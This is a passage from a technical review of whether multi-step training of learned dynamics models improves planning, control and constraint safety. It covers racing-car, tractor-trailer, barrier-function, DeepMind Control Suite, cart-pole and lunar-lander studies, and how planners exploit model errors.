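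The controller tightened the track limits according to the model's predicted uncertainty, but Baader and colleagues did not count how often the car crossed them. With the physical model, the car began to swerve from side to side, which took it into states that the model predicted even less well. Bad control therefore caused some of the extra prediction error, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

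*DynSSM* (Arrafi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) records track violations. Its model uses the car's recent history to adjust the tyre and vehicle parameters of a physical model, keeps those parameters within fixed bounds, and adds a small learned correction. The paper compares it with two other models that combine physics and neural networks, DDM and FTHD. DynSSM uses one-step training, so any advantage comes from its architecture and its use of history, not from a multi-step loss.

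On data from a full-size racing car on a track that was not in the training data, DynSSM cut the one-step error in sideways speed by 74% compared with DDM. The gain nearly disappeared in 0.6-second rollouts, where the average position error was 15.1 cm for DynSSM, 15.5 cm for DDM and 14.3 cm for FTHD. For a simulated 1:43-scale car, DynSSM had more than twice the other models' error in forward speed, but its average position error over 0.3 seconds was 2.3 mm, against 7.6 mm for DDM and 66 mm for FTHD.

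Arrafi and colleagues then gave each model to the same predictive controller, with identical settings, for one simulated lap on each of three new tracks. On the small-scale track, the lap took 4.88 seconds with DynSSM, 5.58 with DDM and 5.62 with FTHD. On the other two tracks, laps with DynSSM were 2% to 3% faster than with the other models. The controller always found a feasible plan, and the car never left the track. On the small track, a nearly thirtyfold difference in rollout error between FTHD and DynSSM affected the lap time but not the number of violations. As with the linear controllers, better prediction improved performance. But nine laps are very few. Even if each lap had a one-in-ten chance of a violation, all nine would be clean 39% of the time.

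DynSSM was faster even though it was not the most accurate on every measure. Arrafi and colleagues credit its consistency and reliability when the controller evaluates it repeatedly. Bounds on tyre grip and other physical parameters should make absurd predictions rarer during the controller's search, which would limit model exploitation. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure consistency directly.

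Tests that removed parts of DynSSM only partly support the explanation. On the small-scale track, two versions with fixed physical parameters left the track almost at once, while a purely neural version with no physical bounds completed the lap in 4.94 seconds. Compared with one of the versions that left the track, the neural version had 1.5 times the error in sideways speed and more than six times the error in turning rate on the full-size car's data. Average accuracy evidently did not determine which versions stayed on the track, but neither did physical bounds. The comparison is only suggestive, because the errors come from a full-size car and the violations from a much smaller one.

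### The same model with a different planner

Reversing a trailer at speed provides a clearer count of violations, because the vehicle can jackknife, meaning that the trailer folds against the tractor. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics*, compared a neural network with a physical model in simulation. Over five seconds of recorded reverse driving, the network's position error was between 2.1 and 4.2 metres in the four test environments, and the physical model's was between 5.8 and 8.1 metres. Both models then served the same type of sampling planner, which heavily penalized jackknifing and leaving the track. Another controller used the physical model with a gradient-based planner. Each combination made 72 reverse runs:

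| Dynamics model | Planner | Completed | Stalled | Jackknifed | Left the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Sampling | 62 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical | Sampling | 41 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Physical | Gradient-based | 31 | 14 | 24 | 3 |

With the sampling planner, the vehicle completed many more runs using the more accurate model, a neural network, but only because it stalled less often. The number of violations was the same, although the vehicle drove faster with the neural network, for example at 47 km/h instead of 23 km/h on asphalt with a target of 50 km/h. The neural network might therefore be safer at any given speed, but the experiment did not hold speed constant.

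The last two rows use the same physical model, which makes the same prediction for any given state and actions, but changing the planner raised violations from 1 to 27. In this experiment, the planner and its settings affected safety far more than the choice between the two models.

A smaller test varied how many past steps the network received as input. When driving forward from one starting point, the vehicle jackknifed in all three runs with four steps of history and in none with eight. Both networks were trained on data with varied road friction. Chen and colleagues did not report the eight-step network's prediction error, so it is unclear whether better accuracy was the reason. If history length alone can have this effect, a study that changes both history length and the training loss cannot show that the loss caused any reduction in violations.

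### Safety filters that look several steps ahead

History length is also the variable behind a large improvement in prediction that Chauhan and Garg (2026), in *BarrierFormer*, report. Their method builds on control barrier functions, a common basis for safety filters. A barrier function $h$ gives each observation $o$ a score that is positive when the robot is safe, and the robot must not let this score fall too quickly. If the score may fall by at most 30% per step, a robot that starts with a positive score always keeps one. The trouble is that an action can satisfy this rule now and still lead to a state where no action satisfies it. BarrierFormer therefore applies the rule along a predicted rollout:

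$$h(\hat o_{t+k+1})\ge 0.7\,h(\hat o_{t+k}),\qquad k=0,\dots,H-1 .$$

The rollout covers $H=6$ steps, or 0.18 seconds, and happens only during training. The trained policy adds a correction to a simple goal-seeking controller and makes no predictions before acting, so prediction error can affect safety only through what the policy has learned.

Chauhan and Garg compared dynamics models that read the last 12 or the last 32 observations, both with one-step training. For a simulated point robot, the longer history cut the average 32-step error from 0.0062 to 0.0033 on types of action sequence absent from training, such as random and wave-shaped ones. This average excludes a test with no action, where the error stayed about the same. On actions from actual controllers, which are closer to what the robot does in use, the 32-step error was about 0.003 with either history.

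They report no safety rate for the longer history, so we can't tell whether this improvement prevented any collisions. The point robot had no collisions in 96 episodes with the shorter history, so the improvement could hardly have prevented any there.

Looking further ahead prevented collisions. The point robot collided in 15 of 96 episodes with $H=1$, in 8 with $H=3$ and in none with $H=6$. Predictions generally become less accurate further ahead, so the policy became safer even though its training relied on less accurate forecasts. Longer rollouts probably helped because they can show dangers more than one step away, if the forecasts are accurate enough.

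In another test, Chauhan and Garg stopped updating the dynamics model and the network's shared features after initial training. Collisions rose from 0 to 9 in 96 episodes for the point robot, from 2 to 17 for a simple car, and from 5 to 6 for a small drone. They suggest that the frozen model's predictions worsened as the policy moved away from the original data. Worse predictions may have caused the extra collisions, but the experiment cannot isolate their effect, because the policy uses the same shared features and freezing them also stopped it from learning features that matter for safety.

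Prediction error probably had little effect on collisions in the full method, because replacing the learned rollouts with the true simulator during training changed the number of collisions by at most one in 96 for each robot. But even with learned rollouts, Chauhan and Garg used the simulator to compute the corrective actions that the policy learned to imitate.

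## Five simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite

Most of the robot and car experiments changed the architecture, the data or the planner along with the training loss. In a more controlled comparison published in 2021, Lutter and colleagues kept the recorded data and the planner fixed, changed one feature of the dynamics model at a time, and measured both long-horizon error and reward. Some of the results are now dated, especially on the hardest task, but the study still gives clear evidence that a longer training horizon can lower the error while making the agent worse at its task.

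### A planner tuned on the true simulator

The DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, describe in detail, is a collection of simulated physical tasks for testing learning agents. Lutter and colleagues chose five of them:

- In cart-pole, a moving cart swings a pole upright and balances it.
- In finger, a jointed finger keeps a hinged body spinning.
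- In ball in cup, a cup swings up a ball that hangs below it on a string, and catches it.
- In walker, a two-legged figure walks in a vertical plane.
- In humanoid, a figure with 21 joints has to stand.

The difficulty varies a great deal, since 4 numbers describe the state of the cart-pole and 54 that of the humanoid.

For each task, the data consisted of 500 episodes from five snapshots of another agent, saved as it learned without a dynamics model. The episodes therefore range from random movement to near-perfect performance, and total about one hour for cart-pole and five hours for humanoid. Lutter and colleagues held back a fifth of the data to measure prediction error, usually over rollouts of half a second. They rescaled reward so that a perfect episode scores 1,000, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

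The experiments used an MPC planner tuned on the true simulator, with the same settings for every learned model. This makes the comparison fair, because no model had a planner adapted to its own weaknesses. But the true simulator has no prediction errors, so there was no reason to limit the search during tuning, and the tuned planner may search more aggressively than is wise with a learned model.

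These are the settings that worked best for deterministic models, which predict a single next state:

| Task | Time step | Training horizon | Time covered by training loss | Planner horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.01 s | 20 steps | 0.20 s | 1.25 s |
| Finger | 0.01 s | 5 steps | 0.05 s | 0.25 s |
| Ball in cup | 0.04 s | 3 steps | 0.12 s | 0.75 s |
| Walker | 0.01 s | 5 steps | 0.05 s | 0.50 s |
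| Humanoid | 0.02 s | 5 steps | 0.10 s | 0.50 s |

On every task, the planner looked five to ten times as far ahead as the training loss did.

### Error kept falling while reward dropped

The comparison of training horizons covers four tasks, because no model could control the humanoid. The agent needed multi-step training to earn a high reward on finger and ball in cup, but such training helped only a little on cart-pole and walker. Lutter and colleagues report that 3 to 5 steps worked best on all four tasks, and that up to 10 steps still beat one-step training.

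At very long training horizons, reward fell on the finger and ball in cup tasks even though the half-second prediction error kept improving. The results therefore support the idea that better long forecasts produce better control when the training horizon increases from one step to a few, but contradict it when the horizon increases from a few steps to many.

The figure of 3 to 5 steps does not match the table of settings, which lists 20 steps for cart-pole, the value a random search found best for reward. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the training horizon made little difference on cart-pole, but it is a reason not to treat 3 to 5 steps as a general rule.

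Lutter and colleagues also tried lengthening the training horizon gradually from one step, in case the full multi-step loss was too hard to optimize at first. Longer horizons again gave lower error, but the reward was the same or worse. On the finger task, a model that reached 5 steps gradually got about as much reward as one with one-step training, and much less than one that used 5 steps from the start. The researchers suspect that the early one-step phase had a lasting effect on the model.

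### Why a longer training horizon might hurt

Long gradients make optimization harder, but that is an unlikely explanation here, because a badly optimized model should also have had a higher error.

On finger, the way error is measured may partly explain the result. The planner uses predictions up to 0.25 seconds ahead, but the error is averaged over 0.5 seconds. A model could therefore lower its average error by improving in the second half of that window, which the planner never uses, while getting worse in the first half and earning less reward.

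Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, describe a trade-off that could produce this pattern. A longer training horizon tends to raise the one-step error $\delta$, but reduces the factor $\Lambda$ by which each further step can multiply an existing error. In the exact form of the earlier bound for neural networks, the error after $H$ steps is at most

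$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^H-1}{\Lambda-1}.$$

Suppose a longer training horizon raises $\delta$ from 1 to 1.3 and lowers $\Lambda$ from 1.2 to 1.1. The bound then rises from 7.4 to 7.9 over five steps but falls from 26 to 21 over ten. The shorter training horizon would be better for a planner that looks only five steps ahead.

In Terver and colleagues' own simulated tasks, planning success rose from one training step to two, then declined with more. On recordings of a real robot arm, where they scored plans by how closely the actions matched the recorded ones, six steps worked best. They attribute the difference to the size of the two effects, and say the reduction in $\Lambda$ matters more on the real data.

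This trade-off does not explain ball in cup well. The planning horizon there is 0.75 seconds, longer than the half-second window, so the planner uses all the steps on which the forecasts improved.

The weighting of the steps is another candidate. Lutter and colleagues gave every step equal weight, so with a long training horizon most of the loss comes from distant steps. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a single latent space*, tested both the horizon and the weighting on a task where an agent moves between two rooms. With 5 training steps, success was 69% when the weights shrank exponentially with distance, 62% when they shrank linearly, and 54% when they were equal. (Benechehab and colleagues also studied weighted losses, on a cart-pole with noisy observations.)

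With exponential weights, success rose from 32% at a training horizon of one step to 69% at five, then fell to 37% at ten. The error in the agent's position ten steps ahead was 12.0 pixels with a one-step horizon, 5.7 with five steps and 8.9 with ten. Success also rose and then fell on finger and ball in cup, but the error there followed a different pattern. Here the five-step model was both the most accurate and the most successful, so a training horizon that is too long can worsen accuracy and control together.

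Lower one-step error often doesn't come with better planning. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026), world models for a block-pushing task became more accurate with each pass through the data, but planning success levelled off after the first pass. Across the fifteen later checkpoints, the correlation between the two was −0.01. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three models of the two-room task, and the one with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. Neither result is surprising, since one-step error doesn't measure how errors accumulate. The results on finger and ball in cup are stronger evidence against the hypothesis because they used multi-step error.

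### The ball that passes through the cup

In the ball in cup task, the agent must swing the ball up and over the rim. In the videos on *generated plans*, the study's accompanying web page, many of the planner's highest-scoring plans instead send the ball straight through the cup.

Given recorded actions, the model predicted that the ball would bounce off the cup. Its predictions for this task remained physically plausible for a full second, although the edges of the cup were inaccurate. Lutter and colleagues found that the ball passed through the cup only during planning, when the search produced action sequences for which the model predicted no collision. Open-loop evaluation could not reveal this model exploitation because the recorded actions did not trigger the error.

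The planner tries so many action sequences that it can easily find such errors. On this task, it tries 200 sequences each time it plans, and it plans 100 times per simulated second. If the model wrongly let the ball through in only one sequence out of a thousand, the planner would still find 20 such sequences every simulated second. It would also favour them, since the model would predict that they bring the ball to the goal sooner.

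The reward probably made the planner more likely to take the shortcut through the bottom of the cup. In the original task, the agent earns 1 while the ball is in the cup and 0 otherwise, so a planner gets little guidance until it happens to catch the ball. Lutter and colleagues replaced this with a reward based on distance to the goal. When the ball hangs below the cup, the most direct way to reduce that distance is through the bottom.

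Squared error may add to the problem near a collision. Suppose a small difference in the ball's approach decides whether it bounces off and ends up 20 cm below the bottom of the cup, or clears the rim and ends up 20 cm above the bottom. If the model can't tell which is more likely, predicting either outcome gives an average squared error of 0.08 m². Predicting the midpoint gives only 0.04 m², even though it puts the ball inside the solid bottom of the cup. Long rollouts create more of this uncertainty because small errors accumulate before the collision. This could explain why long training horizons hurt on the two tasks in which moving bodies collide with each other, but Lutter and colleagues did not test this explanation.

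Tassa and colleagues note that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting instabilities in simulated physics. They therefore ran a variety of agents on every task in the suite and revised the tasks until they were satisfied that the physics was stable and not exploitable. A newly trained dynamics model has not been tested and revised in this way.

Lutter and colleagues measured exploitation as the planner's predicted reward minus the reward the agent obtained. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator. It often did with learned models, although the most common difference was around zero on every task except humanoid.

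Choosing the plan with the highest predicted score causes some overestimation. If 200 plans were equally good and the model's errors in scoring them were independent and Gaussian, the highest-scoring plan would on average be overrated by about 2.7 standard deviations. Halving all the errors would halve the overestimate, which is a reason to want a more accurate model. This argument doesn't apply much to the cup task, where a few large errors cause the problem.

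### A coarser model that worked better

Changing the time step, the amount of time one call of the model covers, produced an even larger mismatch between error and reward. On ball in cup, the agent earned a high reward only with a coarse time step of 1/20 to 1/25 of a second, even though these models had about ten times the error of a model with a step of 1/50 of a second.

Lutter and colleagues explain that the task does not require an accurate path after the ball has bounced. The model only has to avoid predicting that the ball passes through the cup. A model with a coarser step of 1/25 of a second may be better at this because it needs 19 calls to cover the planner's 0.75-second horizon, compared with 38 for a step of 1/50, so it has fewer chances to predict an impossible transition. Its training loss may also have covered more time, since three steps of 1/25 of a second span 0.12 seconds,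 twice as long as three steps of 1/50.

Coarser time steps were not generally better. Cart-pole and finger needed a step of 1/100 of a second, and walker did well with steps between 1/40 and 1/100 of a second. Lutter and colleagues also warn against concluding that higher error is desirable, since each model's error fell and its reward rose as it trained. But error was a poor guide to which of two trained models would control the agent better.

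### Ensembles, random predictions and input noise

Some changes, most clearly the use of an ensemble, raised the reward by making the model harder to exploit. For deterministic models on ball in cup, replacing a single network with an ensemble doubled the reward. On the other tasks the gain was at most 20%, and ensembles of more than five networks did little better than ensembles of five. With a single network, the agent still made progress on every task except humanoid.

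In this study, each rollout used one member of the ensemble from start to finish, and the planner averaged the predicted rewards across members. Suppose a valid plan scores 0.6 in all five networks, and a plan that sends the ball through the cup scores 0.9 in one flawed network and 0.4 in the others. A planner using only the flawed network would choose the invalid plan. A planner using the average would choose the valid one, because the invalid plan averages only 0.5. Averaging doesn't make any individual network more accurate, so if a study changes both ensemble size and training loss, readers can't attribute the improvement to the loss. Averaging helps only if the networks have different flaws, and they could share a flaw where the data are sparse because they all learned from the same data.

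Lutter and colleagues also tested stochastic models, which predict a mean and a spread for the next state and then sample from that distribution. The simulated tasks contain no randomness, but random predictions still make the model's errors harder to exploit, because a plan that depends on a narrow error is likely to miss it in some samples. Ensembles helped these models more than they helped deterministic ones.

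With one-step training, stochastic ensembles earned more reward than deterministic ones. Deterministic ensembles trained with a multi-step loss matched or outperformed the stochastic ones. Only deterministic models received this loss, because there is no exact formula for how a predicted spread changes as it passes repeatedly through a nonlinear network. It is therefore unknown whether multi-step training would also help stochastic models.

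Adding noise to the model's inputs during training produced a similar pattern. Observations in these tasks obey physical constraints that predictions can break. For example, the squares of the sine and cosine of the pole's angle must add to 1. A prediction of 0.8 and 0.7 gives 1.13, which corresponds to no angle. Without the noise, the model is not trained on such states, so its next prediction could be almost anything, and a planner can exploit that. Training on noisy inputs teaches the model to predict possible states from impossible ones.

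Stochastic models needed this noise to solve ball in cup and gained a lot from it on walker, but too much noise lowered the reward. Deterministic models with multi-step training did well without it, probably because multi-step training already exposes the model to its own imperfect predictions. This explanation agrees with the fluid simulations of List and colleagues, where much of the benefit remained after they cut the gradient between steps. Some of the reward gained from a longer training horizon may therefore come from robustness to strange inputs, with lower error on recorded trajectories as a by-product.

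When the agent replanned less often, it had to execute more of each plan before observing the true state again. On walker and ball in cup, deterministic ensembles lost no reward when this happened, while stochastic ensembles lost a great deal. On cart-pole and finger, the two did about equally well. So multi-step training may be most useful when an agent must rely on its forecasts for longer. But the two types of model differed in randomness as well as training loss, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

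### The humanoid that floated

On humanoid, both deterministic and stochastic ensembles failed. The planner found actions that, according to the model, made the figure float in midair, and it overestimated the reward at nearly every time step. In open-loop evaluation, the rollouts visibly diverged from any plausible motion, unlike those of the ball and cup model. Poor prediction therefore coincided with poor control on this task, as the hypothesis predicts for very inaccurate models.

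At the time, Lutter and colleagues knew of only one learned model that could produce stable humanoid rollouts. It used far more data, collected new data as it learned, and kept an internal memory. Prediction has since improved. *Neural Motion Simulator* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a learned model that closely follows a humanoid's motion for 30 steps in an open-loop test, where it is given the actions in advance. However, a model that passes such a test can still be exploitable.

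Several members of the 2021 team also worked on planning. In *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* (2022), Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues combined MPC and a learned model with a separately learned policy that suggested actions to the planner on difficult locomotion tasks. Starting the search from sensible actions should reduce the planner's exploitation of model errors.

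### Reward without a safety cost

Lutter and colleagues did not define a safety cost or count constraint violations. Sending the ball into the bottom of the cup wastes time but violates no constraint, though the same planning error in a robot near a wall would cause a collision.

Walker comes closest to measuring safety, because its reward depends on an upright torso as well as forward speed, but a fall has only a limited effect on the return. Tassa and colleagues designed the suite's tasks without terminal states and recommend episodes of 1,000 steps, each worth at most 1 point. A walker that falls and needs 50 steps to recover therefore loses at most 50 points out of 1,000. As with Minitaur, it could lose just as many by moving a little too slowly.

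A planner's scoring rule can hide failures in a similar way. *How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) describes a planner that scores plans by their average distance from the goal over a few predicted futures. This rule penalizes getting permanently stuck only slightly more than taking a detour, so better predictions of getting stuck would hardly change the planner's choice.

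Adding a safety cost would change the planner's objective, and the study provides some evidence on how well learned models work with a new objective. On the running task, the planner averaged 504 with a deterministic ensemble trained on walking data, slightly more than the 465 it averaged with an ensemble trained on running data. It averaged 590 with the true simulator and only 301 with a stochastic ensemble trained on walking data. Multi-step training may have helped the deterministic ensemble transfer to running, though the two walking-trained ensembles again differed in more than their loss.

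A model may transfer poorly to a new task if its training data lack the relevant states. With a model trained only on random actions, the planner could swing the cart's pole up but not balance it, because random actions never brought the pole near upright. A planner with a safety penalty would need data on falls and collisions, or at least on the states that lead to them. The walker data may well contain falls, since they include early, clumsy attempts, so the same models could have been used to test a penalty for falling.

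## Cart-pole with noisy observations

In the five simulated tasks, the recorded states were exact, and every predicted step had the same weight in the training loss. Benechehab and colleagues expected multi-step training to help most when observations are noisy, as they are with real sensors. They tested it on cart-pole and two other simulated tasks, with a separate weight for each predicted step. Multi-step training often made the forecasts much more accurate, but it hardly changed the return. They published several versions of the study in 2023 and 2024, and grew more cautious about what it showed.

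### Weights that offset the growth of error

Their weighted multi-step loss is the loss $L_h$ given earlier, with a single number $\beta$ setting all the weights:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\beta^j}{\sum_{i=1}^{h}\beta^i}.$$

With $\beta=1$, all steps count equally. A smaller $\beta$ puts more weight on early steps, and a larger one puts more on later steps.

The weights are unequal because a one-step model's error can grow exponentially along a rollout, so the last steps would dominate an equally weighted loss. Suppose the squared error doubles with every step. Over ten steps with equal weights, the tenth step contributes half of the loss and the first contributes 0.1%. With $\beta=0.5$, the weight halves at each step, which cancels the doubling, so every step contributes the same amount.

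Two other weighting schemes worked less well in *Multi-timestep models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the study. When the weights were learned during training, most of the weight soon moved to the first step, where the error is smallest. Setting each weight to the inverse of that step's error gave no improvement over powers of $\beta$.

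### Why noise favors a two-step loss

A system with one variable shows how the loss could help. The true state follows $s_{t+1}=\theta s_t$, and the agent observes each later state with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of variance $\sigma^2$. The task is to estimate $\theta$ from a known starting state $s$ and the next two observations, $o_1$ and $o_2$. Fitting only the first step gives

$$\hat\theta_{\text{one}}=\frac{o_1}{s}=\theta+\frac{\epsilon_1}{s},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

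The two-step prediction is $\hat\theta^2 s$, so fitting only the second step gives, for positive $\theta$ and small noise,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{two}}=\sqrt{\frac{o_2}{s}}=\sqrt{\theta^2+\frac{\epsilon_2}{s}}\approx\theta+\frac{\epsilon_2}{2\theta s},\qquad \text{variance}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{4\theta^2s^2}.$$

The two-step prediction is $2\theta$ times as sensitive to $\theta$ as the one-step prediction, so when $\theta$ is above 0.5, the same noise shifts the two-step estimate less than the one-step estimate. The variance of the two-step estimate is 41% of the one-step variance at $\theta=0.78$ but 2.8 times as large at $\theta=0.3$, so using the second step alone gives a poor estimate of $\theta$ when the state fades quickly.

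However, the square root is concave, so noise biases the estimate downward. With $\theta=0.78$, $s=1$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the bias is only about −0.003, but it grows with the variance of the noise. The second step also doesn't determine the sign of $\theta$, which Benechehab and colleagues assume is known.

Giving both steps equal weight works better than using either alone. By the same approximation, the variance becomes $\sigma^2/\big((1+4\theta^2)s^2\big)$, which is 29% of the one-step variance at $\theta=0.78$. Benechehab and colleagues found no significant bias in this estimate in their simulations. Some of the gain comes from using two observations instead of one, so they also compared the two-step loss with averaging two independent observations of the first step, which halves the one-step variance. The two-step loss still had lower variance, with slightly more bias.

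In real data the starting state is noisy too, which is another reason to expect fitting to multi-step error to help. In the earlier linear example with $\theta=0.9$, where noise made up half the variance of each measurement, a one-step fit converged to 0.45. Fitting the same model only to its two-step error would give $\sqrt{0.405}\approx0.64$, which is still too low but closer to 0.9.

### More accurate forecasts on most datasets

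For the open-loop tests, Benechehab and colleagues used eight datasets: three from cart-pole, two from swimmer (a jointed snake in water) and three from half-cheetah (a two-legged runner). They added noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 5% of the range of the states, and trained the same small network with training horizons of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 steps. For each multi-step loss they tried ten values of $\beta$, from 0.1 to 20, and kept the best.

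They scored forecasts by the share of variance explained, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average state. These are the cart-pole scores, averaged over forecasts of 1 to 100 steps:

| Source of the data | Noise | One-step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0% | 0.972 | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Random actions | 1% | 0.864 | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.954 |
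| Random actions | 2% | 0.508 | 0.690 | 0.812 | 0.836 |
| Unstable learner | 0% | 0.812 | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.931 |
| Unstable learner | 1% | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.653 | 0.679 |
| Unstable learner | 2% | 0.428 | 0.335 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Successful learner | 0% | 0.705 | 0.828 | 0.858 | 0.880 |
| Successful learner | 1% | 0.714 | 0.709 | 0.722 | 0.683 |
| Successful learner | 2% | 0.530 | 0.551 | 0.530 | 0.541 |

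The ten-step loss scored higher than the one-step loss in 20 of 24 cases across all eight datasets and noise levels up to 2%. This is good evidence that the weighted loss improves long forecasts, although the smaller gains may partly reflect the choice among ten values of $\beta$. But on one half-cheetah dataset without noise, two-step training cut the score from 0.52 to 0.27.

Benechehab and colleagues report that the benefit grew with noise on most datasets in forecasts of up to 50 steps. The 100-step scores in the table support this less well. The pattern is clear only for random actions, and for the successful learner the largest gain came without noise.

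On four of the eight datasets, the one-step model scored higher with 1% noise than with none, and on one swimmer dataset its score rose from 0.61 to 0.87. Training on noisy inputs probably stabilized the rollouts, much as it helped the stochastic models of Lutter and colleagues.

Even in the ten-step loss, the best weights fell mostly on the first few steps. Averaged over the datasets, they were centered between 2.1 and 2.7 steps ahead, depending on the noise. Benechehab and colleagues therefore regard the extra terms as a regularizer (an addition that steadies training) for the one-step loss more than as a different objective.

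### Little change in return

The closed-loop test used only the cart-pole data from the unstable learner, with no noise and with 1% noise. The researchers chose this dataset because they hoped it was good enough to produce a successful policy, meaning one with a return above 800.

For each dynamics model, the agent first trained a policy for 500,000 steps inside the model, in 100-step rollouts that started from recorded states. It then used MPC to act in the cart-pole simulator. The policy proposed 500 action sequences, the model rolled each one out for 20 steps, and a learned value function estimated the reward beyond those 20 steps. The agent used the true reward function, so errors in predicting reward from a given state could not affect the comparison.

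Without noise, the agent with the one-step model earned a return of nearly 700. Training horizons of 2 and 4 steps gave slightly higher returns. A horizon of 10 gave no improvement, even when the researchers chose $\beta$ to maximize return instead of prediction accuracy. Yet this horizon had the best average forecast score, 0.93 against 0.81 for one-step training. That difference is uncertain, because the one-step score had a standard deviation of 0.11 across three splits of the data.

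With 1% noise, every agent did much worse. The ten-step loss had a clearer forecasting advantage, at 0.68 against 0.54, but none of the multi-step models chosen for their forecasts improved the return. In the February 2024 preprint, Benechehab and colleagues found a marginal gain for the ten-step loss when they tuned $\beta$ for return. The best value for return, 0.3, puts 70% of the weight on the first step, so it is much closer to one-step training than the best value for forecasts on the same data, 0.75, which puts 26% there.

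The network was apparently not part of an ensemble. The agent follows model-based policy optimization, which normally trains an ensemble, but both 2024 papers describe only one network. Averaging over networks therefore can't explain the small gains, and it couldn't have protected the agent from one network's flaws.

### How the conclusion about noise changed

In the 2023 version, the most optimistic one, Benechehab and colleagues concluded that better forecasts led to better agents when learning from fixed data, but acknowledged that the gains were not statistically significant. They had trained agents on four cart-pole datasets, three times each. The difference between one-step and multi-step training exceeded the uncertainty intervals only on data from random actions, where one-step training gave a return of 309 and the multi-step losses gave 179 to 215. Models with better forecasts tended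 to produce higher returns on one noise-free dataset, but there was no clear relationship on the noisy one.

According to the abstract of the February 2024 preprint, one-step models are strong baselines without noise, and multi-step models are more advantageous with noise. The open-loop results partly support this claim, but the closed-loop results do not. The preprint acknowledges in its conclusion that a noticeable gain in return under noise would require an extensive search for better settings.

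By August, Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues (2024) were presenting *A Study of the Weighted Multi-step Loss Impact on the Predictive Error* at a workshop on failure modes in sequential decision-making. In this version, they still claim that noise makes the loss useful for prediction, but they no longer extend the claim to control. They write that they were surprised to find only marginal gains in return, and only at short training horizons. They end their workshop slides by asking whether prediction score is a good way to choose a model at all.

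The August version fits the evidence better. The noisy test is still weak evidence against multi-step training. Benechehab and colleagues suggest on their poster that the noise was probably too large for the agent to learn any meaningful policy, and if every agent fails, the test can't show which model is better. But control is sometimes possible with 1% noise. In the 2023 version, agents trained on noisy data from a more successful learner earned average returns of 539 to 639.

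### Why better forecasts might not have helped

Benechehab and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the failure of the ten-step loss. One is objective mismatch, since the model is trained to predict recorded states rather than to produce good actions. The prediction score weights all five state variables equally, but balancing the pole may depend mainly on accuracy near the upright position. This explanation is plausible, but the mismatch can't lie only in how the researchers chose $\beta$, because choosing it by return did not help either.

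Another explanation is that the multi-step loss is harder to optimize. In the linear example with $\theta=0.78$ and no noise, once the one-step error receives less than about 23% of the weight, the loss has a false minimum at a negative $\hat\theta$ where training could get stuck. But as in the tasks of Lutter and colleagues, the accurate forecasts suggest that optimization did not fail badly. Harder optimization might still have made the first few steps less accurate, which would affect a 20-step planner even if an average over 100 steps hid it.

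*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) makes multi-step training easier to optimize by replacing the usual Gaussian likelihood loss with one that grows only linearly for large errors. Under the likelihood loss, an error of ten standard deviations pulls on the predicted mean ten times as hard as an error of one, but under the new loss it pulls only about 1.5 times as hard. The new loss kept training on full rollouts stable for every system tested, and losses of this kind improved long forecasts across 18 simulated systems and on data from an unstable robot. These results concern prediction quality, so they don't show whether easier optimization would also have raised the return.

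The remaining explanation is that the search for weights was too coarse. A ten-step loss has nine independent weights, and the researchers tried only ten combinations, so better ones may exist. However, finding them by comparing returns would mean running the agent repeatedly in the real environment, which learning from a fixed dataset is supposed to avoid. In a dangerous environment, the search itself could cause constraint violations.

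The policy may also have exploited errors in the model. It had 500,000 steps to find errors in a single network, and the researchers did not try to keep it away from unfamiliar states, although many methods for fixed datasets do. The study did not compare predicted with actual returns, so it can't show how much exploitation occurred.

### No constraint on the cart

Benechehab and colleagues mention safety only as motivation. In the 2023 version, they warn that compounding error can lead to states that violate physical or safety constraints, but they don't define a safety cost or count violations in any version.

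Return is a poor substitute for measuring constraint violations here too. The reward is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is motionless at the center of the track, but it falls slowly as the cart moves away. One unit from the center, a motionless cart with an upright pole still earns 78% of the maximum. If the constraint required the cart to stay within half a unit of the center, an agent could violate it at nearly every step and still earn a return of about 780, more than the agent with the one-step model did.

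## Lunar lander: prediction improves while control collapses

A study of a simulated lunar lander followed models through training, whereas the cart-pole study compared finished models. It found that the agent can go from landing well to landing badly while its model's forecasts keep improving. The lander study also comes closer to measuring safety than the cart-pole study, because a crash carries a large explicit penalty.

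Smolyanskiy (2026) originally claimed in *Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* that a method using only recorded data could identify which version of a model would control the lander well. Smolyanskiy and Shock withdraw that claim in the current revision, after testing it on more training runs.

### The lander, the model and the planner

The agent observes eight numbers: the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step it fires the main engine, fires one of two side thrusters or does nothing. Apart from small fuel costs, the reward at most steps is the change in

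$$\phi=-100\big(\lVert p\rVert+\lVert v\rVert\big)-100\,|\theta|+10\,(l_1+l_2),$$

where $p$ is the position relative to the landing pad, $v$ the velocity, $\theta$ the tilt, and $l_1$ and $l_2$ are 1 when a leg touches the ground. The lander therefore earns points continually for getting closer, slowing down and straightening up, which is called a dense shaping reward. On the last step, a fixed amount replaces it: −100 for a crash or for leaving the screen, and +100 for coming to rest.

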